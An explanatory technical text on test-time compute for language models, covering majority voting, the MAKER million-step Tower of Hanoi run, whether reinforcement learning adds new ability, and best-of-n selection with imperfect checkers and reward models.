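If a program can check answers without error, it can pick out any correct one, so the user's success rate equals coverage. Without such a program, the simplest method is to take the most common final answer. This is called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes out its working several times at a temperature above zero, and software counts only the final answers. With 40 samples per question, this beat greedy decoding on arithmetic for all four models in the paper. Accuracy for Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

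Voting needs answers that software can match with each other, such as numbers. Two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same text, so each would get one vote.

The usual justification is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about juries. Suppose $N$ jurors ($N$ odd) choose between two verdicts, and each is independently right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

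$$\sum_{i=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right tends to 1 as the jury grows. At $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If $p$ is below one half, the probability tends to 0. At $p = 0.4$, majorities in juries of the same sizes are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time.

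For a fixed prompt, samples from a model meet the independence condition in the sense that each is a separate random draw. But they all come from the same model and share its systematic errors, so $p$ has to be above one half on each question, not just on average. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 78%. A large vote gets 80% of the questions right, and adding more samples doesn't raise that.

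With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes, as long as every wrong answer gets fewer. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that the chance of the correct answer beating a given wrong one tends to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if they are equally probable. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the most probable answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling.

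The speed of convergence depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if there are $A$ possible answers, a vote of $K$ samples returns the most common one with probability at least

$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

With five possible answers and a margin of 15 percentage points, 533 samples guarantee 99%. With a margin of two points, it takes about 30,000. (These are guarantees, and fewer samples often suffice.)

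### One sum that voting fixes and one that it spoils

Suppose a model answers 2,746 + 3,158 correctly, with 5,904, in 40% of samples. In 15% it misses a carry and writes 5,804, and the other wrong answers are all different. Now suppose that on 4,638 + 1,267 it misses the carry more often. It writes the correct answer, 5,905, in 30% of samples and 5,805 in 45%, and the rest are again all different. (The percentages are invented.)

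| | 2,746 + 3,158 | 4,638 + 1,267 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 40% | 30% |
| Vote of 10 is right | 86% | 29% |
| Vote of 100 is right | over 99.9% | 4% |
| Coverage at 10 samples | 99% | 97% |

The two questions have fairly similar single-sample success rates, and both have nearly full coverage at ten samples. Yet a majority vote over 100 samples is almost certainly right on the first question and almost certainly wrong on the second. A user who saw only the votes could not tell the two cases apart, because the leading answer is well ahead in both.

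A majority vote over many samples removes the randomness of sampling and returns the model's most probable final answer, much as greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Voting can be much more accurate than greedy decoding because it adds up the probability of every line of working that leads to the same answer, while greedy decoding follows only one.

In Iyengar's MATH data, majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% accuracy however many samples it used, while coverage reached 98%. Voting improved on the 27% accuracy of a single sample, but on more than half of the problems it failed to select a correct answer that was among the samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an old, small model, and a stronger one would do better on these problems under either measure.

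On harder questions, voting can make small models less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines voting as backfiring on a question when a vote of 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than a single sample. This happened on most problems in a set of hard science questions, and the researchers confirmed the rate on 151 held-out problems. Average accuracy can still rise, because a gain from 50% to 100% on one problem outweighs drops from 20% to zero on two others. The researchers also tried two rules for deciding, from a few samples, which problems to vote on, but neither prevented the losses. Drawing fewer samples doesn't fix the problem either, according to *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), because it makes the vote noisier without changing which answer is most common.

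Models that reason at length are wrong less often, but their remaining errors tend to fall on the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that going from one sample to eight appeared to help models three times as much when they did not reason first. The paper also tested seven ways of weighting samples by how confident the model seemed. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weights almost never changed the winner, and when they did, the new answer was right only 56.3% of the time.

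### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when the right answer leads by a wide margin. A long task may not meet this condition as a whole, but it may be possible to split it into easy pieces that do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. The paper reports that leading models that write out the whole solution in one answer succeed reliably only up to five or six disks.

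The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model outputs a move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the model's earlier working, so it does not grow as the task goes on.

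For each move, MAKER collects replies until one has $k$ more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and samples another. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that badly formatted replies often came from confused reasoning, so they did not repair them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

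We can work out how often such a vote picks the right answer if there is only one wrong answer and the votes are independent. Suppose the right answer wins after $j+k$ right votes and $j$ wrong ones. That particular sequence of votes has probability $p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^{j}$. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^{\,j}(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is and whatever the order of the votes. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so the odds of the right answer winning are $p^k$ to $(1-p)^k$. One of the two answers eventually wins. If $r = (1-p)/p$ stands for the odds against a single vote being right, then

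$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+r^k}$$

For a task of $s$ steps, we raise this to the power $s$. The results below are for $p = 0.99$ and 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| $k=2$ | 1 in 9,802 | effectively zero |
| $k=3$ | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| $k=4$ | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the wrong votes split among several answers, the right answer wins more often than the formula predicts.

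Meyerson and colleagues first estimated various models' error rates by running them on random steps. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, and calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, a lead of three is enough only if the model is wrong on at most 0.36% of replies. They sampled the first vote on each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1.

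The run finished with no errors. Each step needed at least three replies, which meant more than 3.1 million calls. Few further calls were needed, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round. The expected number of votes per step is about $k/(2p-1)$, which is barely more than $k$ when $p$ is close to 1. Stronger reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they made no mistakes.

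Splitting the task into such small steps is essential to keeping the cost down. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, hardly any reply would be entirely correct, and the system would have to keep sampling until several correct replies agreed.

A single successful run is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, since it rules out only success rates below 5%. The error rates on individual steps are better evidence. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice, which suggests that its errors were mostly not tied to particular positions.

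In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and discarding suspect replies removed only some of these cases. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues show, the model read the list of disks on one peg backwards, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and made the same wrong move. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so these votes were not counted together.

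### Which tasks can use this method

The Tower of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. The model only had to carry out a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues gave it. Under that strategy, exactly one move is correct at each point, so software can match the votes. The position contains everything the model needs to know. The steps are about equally easy, and the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test whether models can execute long procedures.

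Voting can fail an entire task at a single position where the model favors a wrong move. Suppose the model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. If sampling continues until one move leads by three votes, the right move has a 23% chance of winning. Requiring a lead of four lowers that to 16%. The whole task then succeeds at most that often, even if the other million steps are perfect. OpenAI's o4-mini had such positions in Checkers Jumping, where Pushkin and Abbé needed to look several moves ahead instead of relying on voting alone.

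The method also helps little when nobody knows how to divide up the work. Finding a proof usually depends on an idea that a model may have only rarely, and a vote would discard it. Writing software involves many decisions with several good answers, which would split the vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They have also begun to let models divide up the task themselves. In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini working this way solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

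### Does reinforcement learning add ability or move coverage into $p$?

Sampling many answers to each question takes a lot of compute, so developers would rather train a model to answer correctly on the first try. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a training problem, a program marks each as right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so, which raises $p$. Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets models solve problems they could not solve before, or mainly increases the frequency of solutions they already sampled.

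Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell.

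Base models get some answers right by luck, especially when the answer is a small whole number, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The result also held for code, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing. But with enough samples, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so a claim that a base model "can" solve a problem has to include the number of samples allowed. Yue and colleagues used at most about a thousand for most of their claims.

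The training method itself gives a reason to expect this pattern. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update depends on how each reward compares with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every $\hat A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time.

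In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to a few of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, coverage at 256 samples was 9.8 points above the base models on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This shows that training can extend what a model solves, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises coverage.

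The replies from October 2026 mostly support the view that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from and split each gain into three parts. The first came from finishing within the token limit more often, and the second from being right more often once finished. The third, "reach", was the gain on problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the loss on problems where the trained model had done the same. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. At first, 144 physics problems seemed to be solvable only after training, but only five still did after more sampling and a reading of the solutions.

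Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, accept Yue and colleagues' measurements but interpret them differently. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table's coverage at 256 samples comes from a separate, larger run.

| | One sample | Vote of 16 | Coverage at 16 | Coverage at 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
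| Base model | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% | 61.4% |

Training nearly doubled the single-sample success rate but did not change coverage at 256 samples. One sample from the trained model was right more often than a majority vote over 16 samples from the base model, so for a user with no checker, training helped more than voting and required a sixteenth as many samples.

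Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, but the software uses the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagree about the most probable next token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-sample accuracy. At 256 samples the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model. So the trained model had learned useful choices, though its own coverage did not reflect their value, perhaps because training had also made its answers less varied. The hybrid's lead over the base model was 5.9 points, but the confidence interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues accept that this does not prove training creates new lines of reasoning.

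Some of those choices are so simple that making them would be hard to call a new ability. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

The dispute is not settled for the strongest systems. The largest models compared by Yue and colleagues and by Yang had 32 billion parameters, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests that longer training can add modest real improvements. For small models, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning. Such training can help someone who takes the first answer, since a solution that appeared once in 50 samples may appear half the time after training. Someone who can check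 hundreds of answers automatically may do better with the base model, because training can also make rare solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that this loss occurs on problems the base model solves only occasionally, which are the ones where repeated sampling helps most.

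## Best-of-n selection with an imperfect checker

Best-of-n selection can keep a correct answer that the model gives only rarely, which a majority vote would discard. The model generates $N$ answers to a question, a checker examines each one, and the system submits one of them. The checker may be a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. It may also be a second language model that judges the answers, or a reward model, a network trained to score them.

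If a checker only accepts or rejects answers, the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the checker rejected them all. If the checker gives scores, the system can submit the highest-scoring answer instead. The choice matters more as the number of samples grows, because the success rate levels off with random selection but can rise and then fall with top-score selection.

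### The precision ceiling

Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability $t$ (the true acceptance rate) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (the false acceptance rate). Let $a$ be the probability that a sample is right and the checker accepts it, and $s$ the probability that the checker accepts it at all. If the single-sample success rate is $p$, then

$$a = tp \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

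Picking an accepted answer at random is equivalent to going through the answers in random order and submitting the first one that the checker accepts. The system reaches the $k$-th answer only if the checker has rejected the $k-1$ before it, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}$. That answer is then right and accepted with probability $a$. Adding these up gives

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1}\,a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

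Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to samples from several models. The factor in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it does not depend on $N$. The success rate therefore approaches $a/s$, the precision ceiling, but never exceeds it.

The table shows the success rate with a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

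| Single-sample success rate | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 9% | 51% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 7% | 15% | 15% |

In the bottom row, 100 samples include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 15% of the time.

The same checker does so much worse on the hard question because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed factor:

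$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $t/f$ is 18, so even odds become 18 to 1, or 95%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, or 67%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 11, or 15%. When correct answers are this rare, most of the answers that a decent checker accepts are still wrong. To reach 95% on the question with a 1% success rate, this checker could accept no more than about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

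On such a question, more sampling mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer. With one sample, the system submits a right answer 0.9% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time, and nothing otherwise. With 100 samples, it submits a right answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 84% of the time. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) likewise proves that the chance of a false acceptance grows with $N$ on hard prompts.

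A test with few samples may not reveal the ceiling. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most $N$ times the average $f$. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, the success rate falls by at most one percentage point with ten samples, but the loss can be large with thousands.

### What false rejections cost

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that false acceptances impose a permanent ceiling, while false rejections only slow progress, because drawing more samples makes up for them. The claim about false rejections is exactly true only if $f$ is zero. Otherwise the ceiling depends on the ratio of $t$ to $f$, so false rejections lower it as well. If the checker in the table accepted only 45% of right answers, the ceiling at $p = 10\%$ would drop from 67% to 50%.

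False acceptances still deserve more attention on hard questions. At $p = 1\%$, raising $t$ from 90% to 94% raises the ceiling from 15% to 16%. Lowering $f$ by the same four points instead, from 5% to 1%, raises it from 15% to 48%.

More samples also can't help if the checker rejects every right answer to a particular question. This happens often when language models write the checkers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested such checkers on examples of right and wrong work and found that some rejected every example for their task. These checkers accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. In one batch, about a third of the 222 checkers rejected everything. An average true acceptance rate of 65% could therefore mean that the checker works well on two thirds of tasks and rejects every right answer on the rest.

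With few samples, a checker can reduce the number of tasks solved. Iyengar used data from an agent attempting the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, with a language model that estimated whether each repair was correct. Submitting the agent's only attempt without a check solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the estimate was above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the check discarded some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong repair would do. The best policy used a lenient cutoff with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more.

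### Weak unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the checker. They counted a program as correct if it also passed the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task, they drew at least 200 programs from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

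One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also converted every number to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones. Other programs that passed the original tests mishandled an empty input or ran too slowly on large ones.

The weaker the model, the more often its programs that passed the tests were wrong, and this relationship was close to linear across several model families. If a strong model's first try is correct more often than a weak model's program that has passed the tests, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. This was true of many of the weaker models compared with GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

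Iyengar repeated the analysis in October 2026 on the same two benchmarks and on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, where the analysis required running 80,403 programs. In this analysis, the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when stronger models wrote them. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and false acceptance rate was 0.97. On MBPP+ it was 0.95 across ten models, and stronger models also had higher false acceptance rates on CodeContests.

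The two papers measure different things, although Iyengar calls this a replication. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so weak tests miss a larger share of them, but the model makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10% of the time (both figures are invented), and the tests accept every right program. With the false acceptance rates above, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

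A false acceptance rate measured on one model therefore can't be carried over to another. Adjusting the cutoff can correct for this when the checker is a reward model, but unit tests have no cutoff to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of the reward models passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When each Llama model had its own cutoff, set to pass 90% of its right answers, only nine did, which is what chance would produce.

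Test quality also varies widely between problems. On most CodeContests problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few, many did.

### How many attempts to allow

If wrong answers carry no penalty, more attempts never hurt under accept-or-reject checking. But a bug that passes the tests and reaches customers may cost far more than a correct program is worth. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each right answer, a penalty to each accepted wrong answer, and zero to no answer, then looked for the best number of attempts.

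For a single question, the best limit on the number of attempts is either zero or infinity. Each attempt has the same chance of producing a correct answer that the checker accepts, and the same chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so if the first attempt is worth making, so is the hundredth after 99 rejections. But a user usually has many questions, some easy and some hard, and doesn't know which are which. The easy ones soon produce an accepted answer. After several rejections, the question is probably hard, and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

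Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with estimates for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of incorrect ones. These figures give the following chances that the system accepts a program at each attempt.

| Attempt | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program |
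|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to add a wrong program than a right one. If the harm is twice as large as the good, the system should stop after one attempt, and if it is ten times as large, the system should not use the model at all.

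In experiments with real samples, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of four models when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one. At lower penalties, the best number varied more between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose sharply with more attempts. The rise was gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

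### Accepted answers that took many tries

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer mathematics problems up to eight times each. A program accepted every response whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted responses from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a response came from.

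| When the program first accepted a response | Judged wrong by the graders |
|---|---|
| First or second attempt | 28% |
| Third or fourth | 35% |
| Fifth to eighth | 49% |

(The easiest problems are not in the top row, because each problem there also had a rejected response among the first two.)

With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 28% and 35% could be. The groups also differ in difficulty, since a problem that takes five attempts is usually harder than one that takes two. The formula predicts a rise for this reason, so the result supports the formula. The result does not mean that a fifth attempt is less trustworthy than a second on the same problem.

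The program's decisions were wrong surprisingly often, given that a response with the wrong final answer should seldom match the reference. Many of the responses it misjudged probably had the right final answer but unsound reasoning. Rao and colleagues call such cases lucky guesses and give an example from a Llama model. Asked for the reciprocal of the decimal part of $\sqrt 2$, the model worked out roughly the right value, drifted into strings of unrelated words, and ended with 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. That response is useful only to someone who needs the number without a proof.

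Two language models that graded larger samples from the same groups found much lower error rates. One judged between 12% and 24% of the responses wrong, and the other between 7% and 13%, although both were instructed to fail right answers with unreliable reasoning. Both found higher error rates among responses that had taken more attempts. A team that uses a language model to measure how often its checker accepts bad work may therefore greatly underestimate the rate.

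### Why the top score can go to a wrong answer

Top-score selection succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that for large $N$ the outcome depends on the extreme upper tails of the score distributions of right and wrong answers, and may have little to do with their averages.

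Suppose the scores follow bell curves. The highest of $m$ scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is then roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

As n grows, the mean's contribution to the highest score stays fixed, while the factor multiplying the standard deviation keeps growing. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers, a wrong answer will eventually score highest, even if wrong answers score much lower on average.

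Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Suppose also that the checker's scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.7 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for wrong answers.

| Score | Share of answers scoring at least this | Chance that an answer with exactly this score is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 20 | 79% |
| 3 | 1 in 570 | 68% |
| 4 | 1 in 49,000 | 30% |
| 5 | 1 in 6.8 million | 3% |

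Drawing more samples raises the winning score, which corresponds to a row further down the table. The system's success rate rises from 50% with one sample to about 77% with ten, then falls to about 73% with 100 and 60% with 1,000, and continues towards zero.

Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up by setting the two expressions for the highest score equal, which gives

$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

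where $c$ stands for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones. In the example, $n^*$ is about 260 samples, whereas a direct calculation puts the point near 3,000. They present the formula as a rough scale and not as the best number of samples, and note that this kind of approximation converges slowly for bell curves.

They also suggest using $n^*$ to decide when to stop sampling. In practice nobody knows which scores belong to right answers, so their method fits two bell curves to the unlabeled scores and assumes the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. If the reward model scores a common mistake higher on average than the right answers, the method will swap the two groups.

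As $N$ grows, the success rate can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The second sample helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The upper tails of the two score distributions determine whether the success rate ends near 1 or near 0. Even when it ends near 1, the failure rate typically shrinks like a power of $N$ if the scores follow bell curves, rather than exponentially as it would with a perfect checker.

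Iyengar reaches a similar result without assuming bell curves. The success rate of top-score selection approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are right, which can be above or below the ceiling $a/s$ for random selection. This share was above the ceiling in the software-repair data. With at least two attempts, submitting the highest-scoring repair beat every cutoff Iyengar tried.

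### Reward over-optimization and its remedies

Researchers call this rise and fall reward over-optimization, or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) attributes it to how reward models are trained. A reward model gives sensible scores to answers like those in its training data. Among hundreds of samples, some will be unlike anything it was trained on, and a few of those will get high scores for reasons such as formatting, so choosing the top-scoring answer selects them.

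Their remedy is to choose pessimistically. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, it replaces the score $\hat r(x,y)$ with

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

where $u$ measures how unusual the answer is and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To measure $u$, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are accurate for familiar answers and poor for unusual ones, so its prediction error serves as $u$.

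The test used Llama 3.2 3B with up to 512 samples per question. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (word problems) | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

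The penalty clearly reduces the damage. But on two of the three test sets, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and submitted the most typical answer. Because the reward model's scores made selection worse there, those results show more about how poor this reward model was than about how to use a good one. Preferring typical answers is also risky on hard questions, where the right answer may be unusual.

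A simpler remedy is to draw answers until one scores above a fixed cutoff and submit that one, which is often called rejection sampling. In the bell-curve example, a cutoff of 2 gives a right answer 77% of the time after an average of 20 samples. A larger budget doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the system stops at the first answer that passes instead of searching for the highest score. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of both methods on a question depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots $t$ against $f$ as the cutoff moves. In experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen and Llama models, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of compute.

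Other versions of rejection sampling limit how far the distribution of submitted answers may differ from the model's distribution, so the system sometimes submits an answer that the checker rejected. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find that these methods work better when the limit is tight, while best-of-n works better when it is loose. Yu and colleagues object that such limits are too restrictive because they penalize all unusual answers equally, including those that are better than typical ones.

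Mukherjee and colleagues also show that any gain from checking depends on $t - f$. In the notation above, a system that samples until the checker accepts an answer improves on a single sample by

$$\frac{a}{s} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}$$

A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, however many samples the system draws.

Selecting from more samples does not always lead to over-optimization. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had models check their own samples and found that accuracy kept improving as they scaled up the search. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning tasks. Whether more samples help or hurt depends on how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones among those it rates highest. Developers can measure this only on questions whose answers they know.

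### Raising the ceiling

A developer can raise the ceiling on a given question only by raising the model's success rate $p$ or the ratio $t/f$. The most direct way to raise $t/f$ is to make the test stricter in ways that right answers still pass. For code, this means adding test inputs that catch more bugs. If $f$ is zero, as it is for formal proofs with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100% whenever $t$ is above zero.

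Adding a second test can raise the ceiling substantially, as two checks on multiplication show. The first repeatedly adds the digits of each number until a single digit remains. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, the factors reduce to 7 and 5, whose product, 35, reduces to 8. The digits of 232,064 also reduce to 8, so the answer passes. This check never rejects a right product, and it accepts about one in nine wrong ones if the errors are random. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the ceiling is therefore 50%. A similar check based on remainders after division by 11 accepts about one in 11 of the remaining wrong products, which raises the ceiling to 92%.

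Real errors are not random, though. Swapping two digits of the product doesn't change its digit sum, so the first check misses every such error. The check with 11 catches a swap of two different neighboring digits. A second checker raises the ceiling only if it catches some wrong answers that the first one misses.

The same reasoning applies to combinations of weak checkers. Suppose ten checkers each accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.75, so ten acceptances multiply them by about 270. An answer that started with a 1% chance of being right would then have a 73% chance. But all ten checkers would accept a right answer only 3% of the time, so this method needs many samples. A system can use fewer samples, with some loss of precision, by raising an answer's score for each acceptance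 and lowering it for each rejection. Language models that act as judges often accept the same wrong answers, so combining real checkers improves the odds less than in this example.

Iyengar tested the combined score from Weaver, a 2025 system that pools many weak checkers, on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On 500 mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score was right between 86% and 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges made the selection. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest combined score was right only about 43% of the time, and a single call to one of the pooled judges did better, at 46% to 49%.

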